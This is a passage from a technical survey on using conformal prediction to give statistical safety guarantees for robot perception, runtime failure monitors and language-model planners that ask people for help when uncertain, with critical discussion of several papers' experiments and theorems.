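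### Replacing the image controller

Some controllers use a single network to turn an image directly into an action, so there is no position estimate to calibrate. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) replaces such a controller with small networks that read the exact state, but only for verification. The machine still uses the image controller. As with the surrogate models in the previous section, the engineer computes a reachable set with the small networks and enlarges it by a conformal limit on the difference. Unlike those surrogates, which replaced the whole system, the small networks replace only the controller, and the engineer keeps the known equations of motion.

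The method trains small networks to imitate the image controller's actions while keeping their Lipschitz constants low, because verification tools compute tighter sets for smoother networks. One small network rarely imitates the controller well from all starting states, so the method divides those states into regions and trains several networks, splitting a region further where the imitation is poor.

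Geng and colleagues compare two ways to measure the difference between the controllers:

- **Per trajectory.** The engineer starts both controllers from the same state and takes the largest distance between their runs at any time step as the score. The calibrated limit enlarges the reachable set at every step.
- **Per action.** The score is the largest difference between the two controllers' actions during the run. The verification tool widens the range of possible actions by the calibrated limit at every step and propagates the effects through the equations of motion.

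The action limit can be much more conservative because the tool must assume that the differences always add up. Suppose a robot moves by the amount of its action at each step, and the two controllers' actions differ by 0.1 in alternating directions. The two runs are never more than 0.1 apart, but with the action limit, the reachable set grows by 0.1 in each direction at every step, or by 2.0 after 20 steps.

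The experiments used three simulated control problems with δ = 0.05. Geng and colleagues divided the starting states into 64 regions for the pendulum, 72 for the mountain car and 625 for the cart-pole, and sampled 60 runs in each. (They give a total of 76,800 runs for the cart-pole, but 625 × 60 is 37,500.) They then divided the starting states into much smaller cells and counted a cell as truly safe if all ten simulated runs from it ended in the goal set. The table shows the percentage of truly safe cells that each method verified. The baseline applies conformal prediction without a replacement controller.

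| System | Conformal prediction alone | Trajectory limit | Action limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

For each method, at least 97.9 per cent of the verified cells were truly safe. When Geng and colleagues generated the images from slightly wrong states, the methods verified fewer cells but made hardly any more false safety claims. With the largest error tabulated for the pendulum, the percentage verified with the trajectory limit fell from 79.4 to 52.7.

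The paper's main theorem is stronger than its calibration supports. According to the theorem, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that all the certified starting states are safe. As with the surrogate models, each region's limit covers only a randomly chosen starting state. It may fail for 5 per cent of the region's starting states, and some of these could be certified.

Whether the action limit holds also depends on how the data are collected. The paper's formula compares the controllers' actions along their own runs, which is sound. But in the procedure the paper describes, the images come from states along the small network's runs. The image controller may visit other states, where the difference between the controllers' actions could be larger.

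### Different limits for different regions

Many robots use a perception network to estimate their position and a separate, small controller that acts on the estimate. The perception error often depends more on the robot's state than on time. For example, images blur at high speed, no matter when in the run that happens. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions and calibrate a separate error limit for each.

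A run's score for a region is its largest perception error inside that region. Each of the M regions gets a failure probability of δ/M, so by the union bound all the error limits hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − δ. With seven regions and δ = 0.05, a finite limit requires at least 139 calibration runs through each region. Taking the union bound over the experiment's 90 time steps instead would require 1,799 runs.

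The verification tool Verisig then computes the reachable set, allowing for the perception error in whichever region the car is in. If the set crosses a boundary between regions, Verisig has to follow each part as a separate branch, which takes more time.

A genetic algorithm searches for boundaries that keep the limits small in regions that the system visits often, and early in the run, because early errors have more time to grow. Waite and colleagues used 500 runs to choose the boundaries, 1,500 others to compute the limits and 2,000 for testing.

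Their experiment used a simulated mountain car, which has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and a perception network that estimated its position from images. The baseline was the method of Cleaveland and colleagues, which sets a different limit for each time step. On a track 1.8 units long, the widest reachable set was 0.115 with seven optimised regions and 0.225 with the baseline. The width depended heavily on the choice of regions, rising to 0.203 with seven regions of equal width and 0.456 with two optimised regions. Computing the best result took about five times as long as computing the baseline.

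The follow-up by Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, allows each region its own failure probability δ_i, provided that these add up to δ. The optimiser can then assign a higher failure probability to a region with large errors, where this shrinks the limit most, and a lower one elsewhere. The regions can also split the state space along several variables at once. The verification tool merges branches whose reachable sets are close together, which saves time but makes the resulting set somewhat larger.

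The experiments tested the method on the mountain car and on a model of a tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR. The racing car experiment used 1,000 runs to choose the regions, 1,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. The target was 95 per cent coverage. The table compares the smallest reachable-set sizes each method achieved, summed over all time steps.

| System | Limits set by | Total size | Observed coverage | Computing time |
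|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | region | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain car | time step | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | region | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | time step | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

The regional limits reduced the total size by 21 per cent for the mountain car but by only 0.5 per cent for the racing car. The racing car's guaranteed distance from the wall rose from about 20 centimetres to about 21. The follow-up also used a stronger baseline, in which the time-based method had 200 runs instead of 100 to choose its weights. This reduced the method's widest set for the mountain car from 0.225 to 0.177, so the earlier comparison had overstated the advantage of regions.

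Giving each region its own failure probability helped less than the choice of regions. The best mountain car result used equal probabilities, and for the racing car with nine regions, unequal probabilities reduced the total size from 2.498 to 2.456 square metres. Merging branches was more useful. Allowing at most 100 branches per step instead of 300 cut the computing time by about half and left the guaranteed distance from the wall unchanged.

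In both papers, the calibration runs used the controller being verified, so a different controller would need new runs. The mountain car's controller also received the true speed, because a single image does not show it. The perception network had trained without blur, so both papers present the blurred images as a test of unfamiliar conditions. But the calibration and test images had the same blur, so the runs were still exchangeable. The experiment therefore did not test blur that appears only after calibration.

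### Adjusting the detector for any planner

*Perceive With Confidence* gives a guarantee for new rooms without requiring a particular controller. Dixit and colleagues enlarge the boxes that an object detector draws around obstacles, and any safe planner can then use the enlarged boxes. Each calibration case is a whole room in which the engineer knows the true position of every obstacle.

A room's score is the smallest enlargement of the detector's boxes that makes them cover all the obstacles from every viewpoint in the room. The worst viewpoint determines the score, so the enlargement does not depend on the robot's route. In a new room from the same distribution, the enlarged boxes cover all the obstacles from every viewpoint with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the chosen failure probability.

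The guarantee is calibration-conditional and holds with 99 per cent confidence over the draw of the calibration rooms. For 400 rooms and ε = 0.05, this requires using the 390th smallest score instead of the 381st. The engineer cannot check every viewpoint, so Dixit and colleagues use a fixed sample of states that any planner could use. Strictly, the guarantee covers only planners that use the detector from those states.

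Enlarged boxes can block much of a room at first. As the robot moves, it gets new boxes from other viewpoints and treats a place as occupied only if the boxes from all viewpoints so far include it. This does not increase the failure probability, because if the limit holds for the room, every set of boxes covers the obstacles, and so does the overlap of these sets. The collision probability is also at most ε if the obstacles stay still, the robot knows its own state and the planner accounts for how quickly the robot can stop or turn.

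Dixit and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated rooms with one to five chairs. They compared it with the original detector, a version fine-tuned on similar rooms, and a conformal method that averages the errors over viewpoints. For every ε they tested, the proportion of rooms in which the robot mistook part of an obstacle for free space was below ε with their method and above ε with the averaging method.

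Closed-loop shift is only one possible reason for that failure. The test counted a room as failed if the robot made even one mistake during the trial, but the averaging method limits only the average error rate over viewpoints. A detector that is right from 95 per cent of viewpoints would often make at least one mistake during a trial, even without any shift.

The hardware test used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. Dixit and colleagues again compared their method with the averaging method, and they report that the experiments support the safety guarantee. Across simulation and hardware, they report safety improvements of up to 40 per cent over the baselines, with modestly fewer completed tasks. However, 30 trials allow only a rough check of the collision rate. Even if none ended in a collision, an engineer could be 95 per cent confident only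 that the rate was below about 10 per cent.

### Where the true states come from

To calibrate a perception system, the engineer must know the correct outputs. Yang and colleagues assume a source, such as a simulator, that can supply many readings at any exact state. *Bridging Dimensions* assumes a test facility with extra position sensors or people who label the images. *Perceive With Confidence* requires the true positions of the obstacles in every calibration room, real or simulated from real data.

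The robot does not need exact positions in deployment, but they are easiest to obtain in a laboratory or a simulator, where the images differ from those on a street. Lindemann and colleagues suggest handling the gap between simulated and real images with robust conformal prediction, which is explained in a later section.

The reference measurement also has error. If it is accurate to within 2 centimetres and the calibrated limit is 30 centimetres, the true perception error could be as large as 32 centimetres, so the planner should use that as its limit.

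The grid and regional methods need true states from only one environment, and their guarantees apply only there. Ten thousand labelled images from one room count as a single case when the guarantee is about new rooms. Similarly, a guarantee for new buildings requires true obstacle positions from many buildings like the ones where the robot will work.

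## How can failures be predicted while the system runs?

Checks before deployment give one probability for all future runs, but the first part of a run often indicates how that run will end. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a random process that must stay within set limits from step 150 to step 250. Half of its runs succeed, so before a run starts, the best estimate of its chance of success is 50 per cent. After 100 steps, a neural network can use the path so far to predict that run's outcome with more confidence.

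Predictive runtime verification uses such forecasts to monitor a machine while it runs. At time t, the monitor uses the states up to x(t) to compute a lower bound on the robustness value of the complete run. It raises an alarm unless this bound is above zero. After an alarm, the machine can switch to a more cautious controller or call a person.

### Two ways to bound the robustness value

Lindemann and colleagues propose a direct and an indirect method. Both need a predictor for the remaining states, and the experiments used a recurrent neural network.

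The direct method joins the observed and predicted states into one predicted run and computes its robustness value, ρ̂. The engineer does the same for each of K calibration runs, cutting them off at the same time t. The score of a calibration run is ρ̂ − ρ, where ρ is its actual robustness value, so the score is positive if the forecast was too optimistic. Split conformal prediction turns the scores into a limit C, and for a new run

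ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C

with probability at least 1 − δ. The monitor stays silent if ρ̂ is greater than C.

The indirect method first calibrates the predicted states by computing a radius for every future step, with a union bound over the steps. It then takes the worst value of each simple condition within the resulting regions and combines these values, using the rules for "and", "always" and "eventually", into a lower bound for the whole requirement. Negation would turn a lower bound into an upper one, so the engineer must rewrite the requirement without "not" beforehand, which is always possible.

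Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall for the next ten steps. The predicted distance is smallest at step 3, at 1.4 metres, and is 1.5 metres at step 10. The direct method subtracts C from the smallest predicted margin, ρ̂ = 0.4. If C is 0.3, the lower bound is 0.1 and the monitor raises no alarm. In the indirect method, the radius might be 0.2 metres at step 3 and 0.6 at step 10. The worst-case margins are then 0.2 and −0.1, so the monitor raises an alarm. The indirect method is more cautious, but it also identifies step 10 as the problem, and a planner can use that information to change the route.

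With either method, the engineer can keep the same predictor when the requirement changes. The direct method needs a new C for each requirement, but the engineer can compute it from the same recorded runs. The indirect method's regions hold simultaneously, so the engineer can use them to check several requirements at once without dividing δ among them.

### The aircraft and the car

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 that manoeuvred to avoid the ground. The requirement was to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds, and δ was 0.05. They used 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. The indirect method's union bound over 200 steps requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. With 5,680, the indirect method sets the radius at each step to the largest calibration error at that step, while the direct method uses the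 5,397th smallest score. Every test run that either method predicted would meet the requirement did so, but the indirect method's lower bounds were visibly further below the true values.

In the second test, a car had to follow a long left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. One controller had learned by imitation, and the other used a barrier function learned from expert demonstrations. The first requirement limited the car's distance from the centre of the lane to 2.25 after ten seconds of driving. The second required the car to recover soon after drifting by 1.25 or more, and then to stay closer to the centre for five seconds. Each controller had only 200 calibration runs, too few for the indirect method, so the table shows results only for the direct method, from 100 test runs per controller.

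| System and requirement | Calibration runs | Runs in which the bound held | Runs cleared that violated the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 5,680 | 96 | 0 |
| Car with imitation controller, lane limit | 200 | 95 | 1 |
| Car with barrier controller, lane limit | 200 | 95 | 0 |
| Car with imitation controller, recovery | 200 | 98 | 1 |
| Car with barrier controller, recovery | 200 | 92 | 2 |

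With 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs, the number in the third column typically varies by two or three by chance, so the 92 is compatible with the target of 95. The last column leaves out runs that fail after an alarm, so it does not show how many failing runs the monitor caught.

The survey discussed earlier repeats the F-16 comparison with another requirement and 700 calibration runs, replacing the union bound with the single score for a whole trajectory. Over 500 repetitions, the direct bound held in 93.4 per cent of cases, and chance could explain the difference from the 95 per cent target. The indirect bound held far more often than required and was still looser than the direct one. The union bound therefore explains only part of the indirect method's looseness. The rest comes from assuming that all the predicted states err in the worst direction at once.

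Both guarantees apply to a check at one fixed time, which was t = 230 in the first F-16 experiment. A monitor that makes ten checks during a run, each with δ = 0.05, could compute at least one wrong bound in up to half of all runs. The engineer can avoid this by using the largest score over all ten checks as the run's single score, as in the methods for whole trajectories.

### Imitating a model checker

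A model checker is a program that decides whether a system meets a requirement from a given state, but it is usually too slow to monitor a machine while it runs. Luca Bortolussi, Francesca Cairoli and Nicola Paoletti therefore developed neural predictive monitoring, which trains a neural network to reproduce the model checker's answers. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli et al., 2023) reviews this work.

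The engineer draws states at random and has the model checker label each one as safe or unsafe. A state with several possible futures counts as safe only if all of them meet the requirement. States that the checker cannot decide count as unsafe. The network learns from these labels, and during operation it needs only one quick evaluation per state, however complicated the system is.

The monitor uses a second set of labelled states for calibration. Each state's score is one minus the likelihood that the network assigns to its correct label. For a new state, the monitor computes a p-value for each of the two labels. This is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as large as the score the new state would have if that label were correct. The prediction region contains every label whose p-value exceeds δ.

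If "safe" has a p-value of 0.60 and "unsafe" has one of 0.02, the prediction region at δ = 0.05 contains only "safe". If both values are above 0.05, the region contains both labels and the verdict is ambiguous. If both are below it, the region is empty, which suggests that the state is unlike the calibration states. Cairoli and colleagues train a second classifier to learn which combinations of p-values tend to accompany wrong verdicts, and the monitor rejects verdicts with those combinations. The engineer can also send the states with rejected verdicts to the model checker and add them to the training data. The conformal guarantee covers the prediction regions but not this learned rejection rule.

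When a system has random disturbances, some runs from the same state succeed and others fail, so a single safe-or-unsafe label describes the state poorly. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022), by the same three researchers, instead predicts an interval for the robustness value. The engineer simulates many runs from each training state and trains a network to predict a low and a high quantile of their robustness values. Each calibration run's score is how far its actual robustness value falls outside the predicted interval, and is negative if the value falls inside. The monitor then moves both ends of the interval outwards by the calibrated limit. With a limit of 0.1, an interval from 0.3 to 1.2 becomes 0.2 to 1.3, which is all above zero, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the network's intervals were too wide, the limit is negative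 and the intervals shrink.

These intervals are wider in states where the future is less certain, whereas the direct method of Lindemann and colleagues subtracts the same C for every run. However, each new requirement needs new labels and a newly trained network. The researchers demonstrated the method on four simulated random processes. A single interval is also uninformative when a system has distinct possible futures, just as a single disc is uninformative about which way a pedestrian will go at a fork. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) addresses such systems.

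All these guarantees assume that the calibration states come from the same distribution as the states seen in operation. Successive states of one run do not count as separate calibration cases.

### A silent monitor can pass the test

The direct and indirect methods limit the probability that the monitor raises no alarm and the run then fails. This guarantee is weak when failures are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of runs fail and δ is 0.05. A monitor that never raises an alarm misses every failure, but it still meets the guarantee because those misses occur in only 1 per cent of runs, below the permitted 5 per cent.

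Calibration may not correct such a monitor. If the predictor is far too optimistic about every run that fails, those runs have the largest scores but make up only the top 1 per cent. The limit C lies near the 95th percentile, so the size of the scores above it does not affect it.

If a share q of all runs fail, the guarantee ensures only that at most a share δ/q of failures is missed. To miss at most 5 per cent of failures when q is 1 per cent, the engineer must set δ to 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 calibration runs. The engineer must also know q, which can change after deployment.

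### Calibrating on failures alone

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) directly limits the share of missed failures. Its method uses only the calibration cases that turned out to be dangerous. It is one of a group of conformal methods that calibrate each category separately, and Cairoli and colleagues recommend a version of this approach for rare labels.

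A driver-warning system might count a case as dangerous if another car comes closer than a set distance. The monitor has only a predicted distance, g. Apart from details of rounding and tie-breaking, the method works as follows.

1. Keep the M recorded cases in which the other car did come too close, and discard the rest.
2. Sort their predicted distances from smallest to largest, and take the one in position ⌈(M+1)(1−ε)⌉ as the threshold, where ε is the permitted share of missed failures.
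3. In operation, raise an alarm whenever g is at or below the threshold.

A new dangerous case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, so by the rank argument its predicted distance is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − ε. The calculation uses only dangerous cases, so the guarantee does not depend on how common they are. A team can therefore collect more of them on purpose, provided they resemble the ones that occur in operation. The recordings must come from drives without warnings, because a driver who brakes at an alarm can turn a dangerous case into a safe one.

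For ε = 0.05, the threshold is finite once the team has recorded 19 failures. If 1 per cent of runs fail, collecting 19 failures takes about 1,900 ordinary runs, nearly as many as the 1,999 calculated above. The method saves data only if the team can find failures faster than they occur in ordinary runs, for example by using a simulator.

Luo and colleagues contrast their method with standard statistical learning, which gives a calibration-conditional guarantee but, by their calculation, needs a number of failures proportional to 1/ε². For ε = 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 600. That is more than necessary, because the formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality. By the Beta law from the opening section, 59 independent failures are enough if the threshold is the largest predicted distance among them. The calibration-conditional guarantee therefore needs about three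 times as many failures as the weaker guarantee of their method, rather than the thirty times their formula implies.

### The price in false alarms

The method puts no upper limit on false alarms. With 19 failures, the threshold is the largest predicted distance of any dangerous case. One dangerous case with a large predicted distance can therefore raise the threshold enough to cause alarms in almost every safe case.

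Luo and colleagues prove that, with fewer recorded failures, a monitor that uses only the new prediction's rank among them cannot avoid false alarms. With nine recorded failures, a new failure is equally likely to take any of ten ranks, so a monitor that stays silent at one of these ranks misses 10 per cent of failures. To miss only 5 per cent, it must raise an alarm with a probability of at least one half at every rank, so at least half of all safe cases cause an alarm. In general, with M recorded failures and a permitted miss rate of ε, the false alarm rate is at least 1 − (M+1)ε.

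The driving experiments used recorded traffic and Trajectron++, an existing trajectory predictor. The nuScenes data set contains 952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, and the Lyft data set contains about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. Luo and colleagues took one trajectory from each scene to make the cases exchangeable, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Calibration used 50 to 70 dangerous cases for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. The share of missed dangers stayed within the theoretical limit on both data sets, and the false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1 per cent.

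Warnings of failed grasps came with more false alarms. A network predicted the probability that a robot gripper would pick up and move a synthetic object, and the monitor raised an alarm when this probability was too low. With ε = 0.05, the monitor missed 5 per cent of failures and raised an alarm before 11 per cent of successful grasps. With ε = 0.10, it missed 10 per cent of failures and the false alarm rate fell to 4 per cent. Neither the driving nor the grasping experiments compared the monitor with another method or tested it on a robot in operation.

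At these rates, the share of an operator's alarms that are false depends on how often grasps fail. If 10 of 1,000 grasps fail, the stricter setting catches 9 or 10 of them and produces about 109 false alarms, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. The looser setting catches 9 and produces about 40 false alarms.

Luo and colleagues also replaced the network's predictions with random numbers. The share of missed failures stayed within its limit, because the monitor raised an alarm in 90 to 95 per cent of successful grasps. A monitor that always raises an alarm misses no failures, so a useless monitor can meet this limit, just as it can meet the earlier limit on silent failures. Whether the alarms are useful depends on how good the predictor is.

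### Detecting failures of learned robot policies

Recent detectors monitor vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A task such as "put the cup in the drawer" is hard to express as an STL requirement, so these detectors learn a failure score from recorded attempts and update it during the task. They raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

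*SAFE* (2025) is a detector of this type for policies that perform many tasks. *FailureSpot* (2026) adopts SAFE's method of setting the threshold from successful runs only. The threshold varies over time because the failure score of a normal run does too. The engineer records new successful runs and calibrates a curve that, with probability at least 1 − α, stays above the scores of another successful run throughout. At most a share α of successful runs should therefore cause a false alarm. This guarantee does not limit the share of missed failures, so even a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it.

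Calibrating on successful runs is convenient when a policy usually succeeds, and it does not require recordings of every kind of failure. However, *FailureSpot* calibrates on tasks used to train the detector and also reports results on new tasks. Runs of the new tasks are not exchangeable with the calibration runs, so for them α is only a setting that trades false alarms against missed failures. The experiments covered three vision-language-action policies, π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA. *SAFECAST* (2026) aims to make failure detection more robust for the same class of policies, while *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) covers policies that use generative models to produce their actions.

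A detector should also warn before damage occurs. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) combine a visual detector of current failure with a network that predicts how the proposed action will change the risk. They report that the combination balances accuracy and early warning in experiments in simulation and on real robots, but they state no limit on false alarms or missed failures.

The method of Luo and colleagues could limit how often warnings come too late. If a robot needs two seconds to stop, the engineer can take, for each recorded failure, the highest failure score reached at least two seconds beforehand. A threshold calibrated on these scores limits the share of failures that don't trigger an alarm at least two seconds ahead. This threshold will usually be lower than one that also accepts late alarms, so it will cause more false alarms.

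A team with recordings of both successes and failures can compute two thresholds for the same detector. It uses the failures to find the highest threshold that still catches enough of them, and the successes to find the lowest threshold that avoids too many false alarms. If the second threshold is below the first, any threshold between them meets both targets. If it is above, the team must improve the detector or relax one of the targets.

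Neither threshold is reliable if the runs change after calibration. A robot that has only failed by dropping objects may start crushing them, and a threshold calibrated on dropped objects does not cover that failure. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) extends the direct and indirect methods to handle changes of limited size, as a later section explains.

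## When should a language-model planner ask for help?

The failure detectors in the previous section monitor a robot while it acts. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can also fail earlier, by choosing the wrong action. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter, the instruction is ambiguous, and the metal bowl could start a fire. Many such robots plan with a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text, and the LLM may assign a high probability to the wrong bowl.

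*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should act and when to ask a person. In its method, KnowNo, the prediction region is a short list of possible actions.

### From probabilities to a question

1. The LLM receives a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four different next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
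2. The LLM receives the list as a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it gives to the letters A to E as the next piece of text become the probabilities of the options.
3. The software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − C, where C is the calibrated limit on the score.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

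To compute C, the engineer collects tasks with known right answers. Each task's score is one minus the probability of its right option. If C is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and "not listed" 0.15, it keeps both bowls and asks which to use. With probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it would use the plastic bowl without asking.

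The robot chooses correctly whenever the right option is on the list, because that option is either the only one listed or the one the person picks. Split conformal prediction puts the right option on the list with probability at least 1 − δ, so the plan is right with at least that probability.

The multiple-choice format matters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. When Ren and colleagues scored complete sentences instead of letters, requests for help rose from 18 to at least 32 per cent of tasks for one kind of vague instruction, and from 79 to 100 per cent for another.

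The calibration set had 400 tasks, and C was chosen so that the guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence for the particular set drawn. For a target of 85 per cent, C is then the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. Labelling the 400 tasks took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

### Several decisions in one task

A robot that sorts three objects makes several choices, and each choice changes the situation it faces next. Single steps are therefore not exchangeable, so KnowNo calibrates on complete tasks, much as the trajectory methods calibrate on complete runs. A task's score is set by the step where the correct option had the lowest probability. If the correct options had probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

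If a new task's score is at most C, the right option has a probability of at least 1 − C at every step, so it is on every list. The robot can therefore build the lists one at a time with the same threshold.

The guarantee holds even though the calibration sequences contain only correct actions, and a deployed robot may make a mistake and then face a situation unlike any of them. Until the first mistake, the robot's task follows the same distribution as the calibration tasks. After that mistake, the task already counts as a failure.

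Some steps have several acceptable actions, for example when the person would be happy with either of two sodas. The calibration then follows the acceptable action with the highest probability. During the task, the person must also pick the acceptable action with the highest probability, because another choice could lead to a sequence not represented in the calibration.

### What the experiments found

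In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls on a table. The instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle"), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the green bowl"). The target success rate was 85 per cent, and each method had 200 test runs for each kind of vagueness. KnowNo's success rates were the closest to the target overall. It asked for help in 18 per cent of tasks with vague objects, 79 per cent with vague numbers and 69 per cent with vague positions.

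The main baseline, Simple Set, uses the same probabilities without calibration. It adds options in order of probability until their sum exceeds the target. At equal success rates, KnowNo's help rate was up to 24 percentage points lower. A second baseline ran the LLM with 20 different prompts and counted how often it chose each option. This sometimes worked well, but it took 20 times as much computation, and sometimes the LLM didn't choose the right option under any of the prompts.

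Ren and colleagues also tested KnowNo on real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which were included in the prompt, with 50 runs each for KnowNo and Simple Set. A mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away objects in an office kitchen. Before both tests, they tuned Simple Set in simulation to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo, so that they could compare how much help each method asked for.

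| Robot task and target | Method | Right plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for less help than the baseline, but it still asked often. In the kitchen, help raised the share of right plans from 62 to 87 per cent. KnowNo asked for help in 67 per cent of tasks, though 25 per cent would have been enough for this gain if it had asked only when the plan was wrong. In the food test, a person had to step in during nearly every run, and about a quarter of the plans were still wrong.

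A better language model would make only some of these requests unnecessary. If a person wants the block on a particular side of the bowl but says only "next to", the instruction doesn't specify which side, so even a perfect model has to spread its probability over several positions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the choice of an action, not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot carried out about 86 per cent of its chosen actions successfully, which explains why it completed only 76 per cent of tasks although its plans were right in 87 per cent. To complete 85 per cent of tasks with the same skills, it would need the right plan in about 99 per cent of them, so it would have to ask for help even more often. The guarantee also assumes that the text description of the scene is correct.

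It also assumes a reliable helper. If the helper answered one in ten requests wrongly, the kitchen robot's success rate could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points.

A failure rate averaged over tasks can hide dangerous failures. The kitchen instructions came in seven equally frequent types, one of which was potentially unsafe requests, such as putting a bowl on the stove. These requests made up 14.3 per cent of the tasks, less than the permitted failure rate of 15 per cent, so a robot could fail at all of them and still meet the guarantee. To rule this out, an engineer has to calibrate separately on unsafe requests, as with the foggy runs in the opening section.

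The calibration tasks must also resemble the tasks in deployment. Ren and colleagues drew both from the same lists of objects and instructions. A household with different objects, or with people who phrase instructions differently, would need its own calibration tasks. A later section covers methods that keep learning from a person's corrections.

The guarantee does not require the LLM's probabilities to be accurate. GPT-3.5 favoured the options labelled D and E regardless of their content. When KnowNo used GPT-3.5 in a kitchen test without the real robot, 87 per cent of its plans were still right, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of tasks instead of 67. If a model gave every option the same probability, all five would stay on the list and the robot would always ask.

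Ren and colleagues prove that KnowNo keeps the lists as short as possible on average if the LLM's probabilities are correct. But a short average length does not necessarily mean few requests for help. With an average of two options, the robot asks in every case if all lists have two options, but in only half of cases if half the lists have one option and half have three.

### Giving the language model smaller decisions

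Yiannis Kantaros's group at Washington University in St Louis reduced the number of requests by giving the LLM easier questions. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner called HERACLEs. The user writes the mission in linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL that deals with the order of events and has no numerical margins. The formula's basic statements are sub-tasks in ordinary language. For instance, a mission might require the robot to deliver an apple or a drink, and then a pen.

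In HERACLEs, a conventional algorithm reads the formula and selects the next sub-task. The LLM then chooses the actions for that sub-task, with a threshold calibrated on complete missions. If more than one action passes the threshold, HERACLEs first looks for another sub-task that would also advance the mission, and asks a person for help only if there is none.

Wang and colleagues tested HERACLEs on 111 simulated missions, with 20 calibration sequences for each mission, and repeated the test 100 times. KnowNo received the same missions in ordinary language.

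| Language model | Target | HERACLEs: right plans | HERACLEs: help rate | KnowNo: help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13b | 90% | 93.3% | 9% | 81% |
| Llama 2-13b | 95% | 97.2% | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3-8b | 90% | 91% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3-8b | 95% | 98.1% | 24% | 71% |

The difference comes from splitting up the mission, since both planners calibrate in the same way. In another test, the robot had to deliver four objects. The help rate was 10 per cent when each delivery was a separate sub-task, and it rose to 35, 50 and 85 per cent as the researchers merged two, three and then all four deliveries into one sub-task. Splitting up the mission reduces requests for help partly because the user has already done some of the work by writing the formula.

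The tests used new calibration data for every mission, so they check the marginal guarantee, not the coverage a robot would have if it reused one set of 20 calibration sequences.

### Several robots

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each of 15 robots can choose among 28 actions, the team has about 5 × 10²¹ joint actions. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) let the robots choose one after another instead. Each robot picks from its own 28 actions, taking into account what the others have already chosen. The score is again that of the worst decision in the mission, so one threshold covers all robots and all steps.

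The planner, S-ATLAS, used GPT-3.5 and 30 calibration sequences per mission in tests on 110 simulated household missions with up to 15 robots. It found the right plan in 94.6 per cent of cases when the target was 90 per cent, and in 96.6 per cent when the target was 95. It asked for help on 4.4 per cent of decisions at the lower target and 8.1 per cent at the higher one. These rates look low because they are per decision. A mission with three robots and seven steps has 21 decisions, so at 4.4 per cent, about 60 per cent of such missions would need help at least once if the requests were independent.

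The baseline treated the team as one robot that chooses a joint action. This was practical only for two robots, with 784 joint actions. Over 20 missions with Llama 3-8b and a target of 90 per cent, the help rate was 30 per cent for the baseline and 8 per cent for S-ATLAS. Planning took 24 minutes with the baseline and 4 minutes with S-ATLAS.

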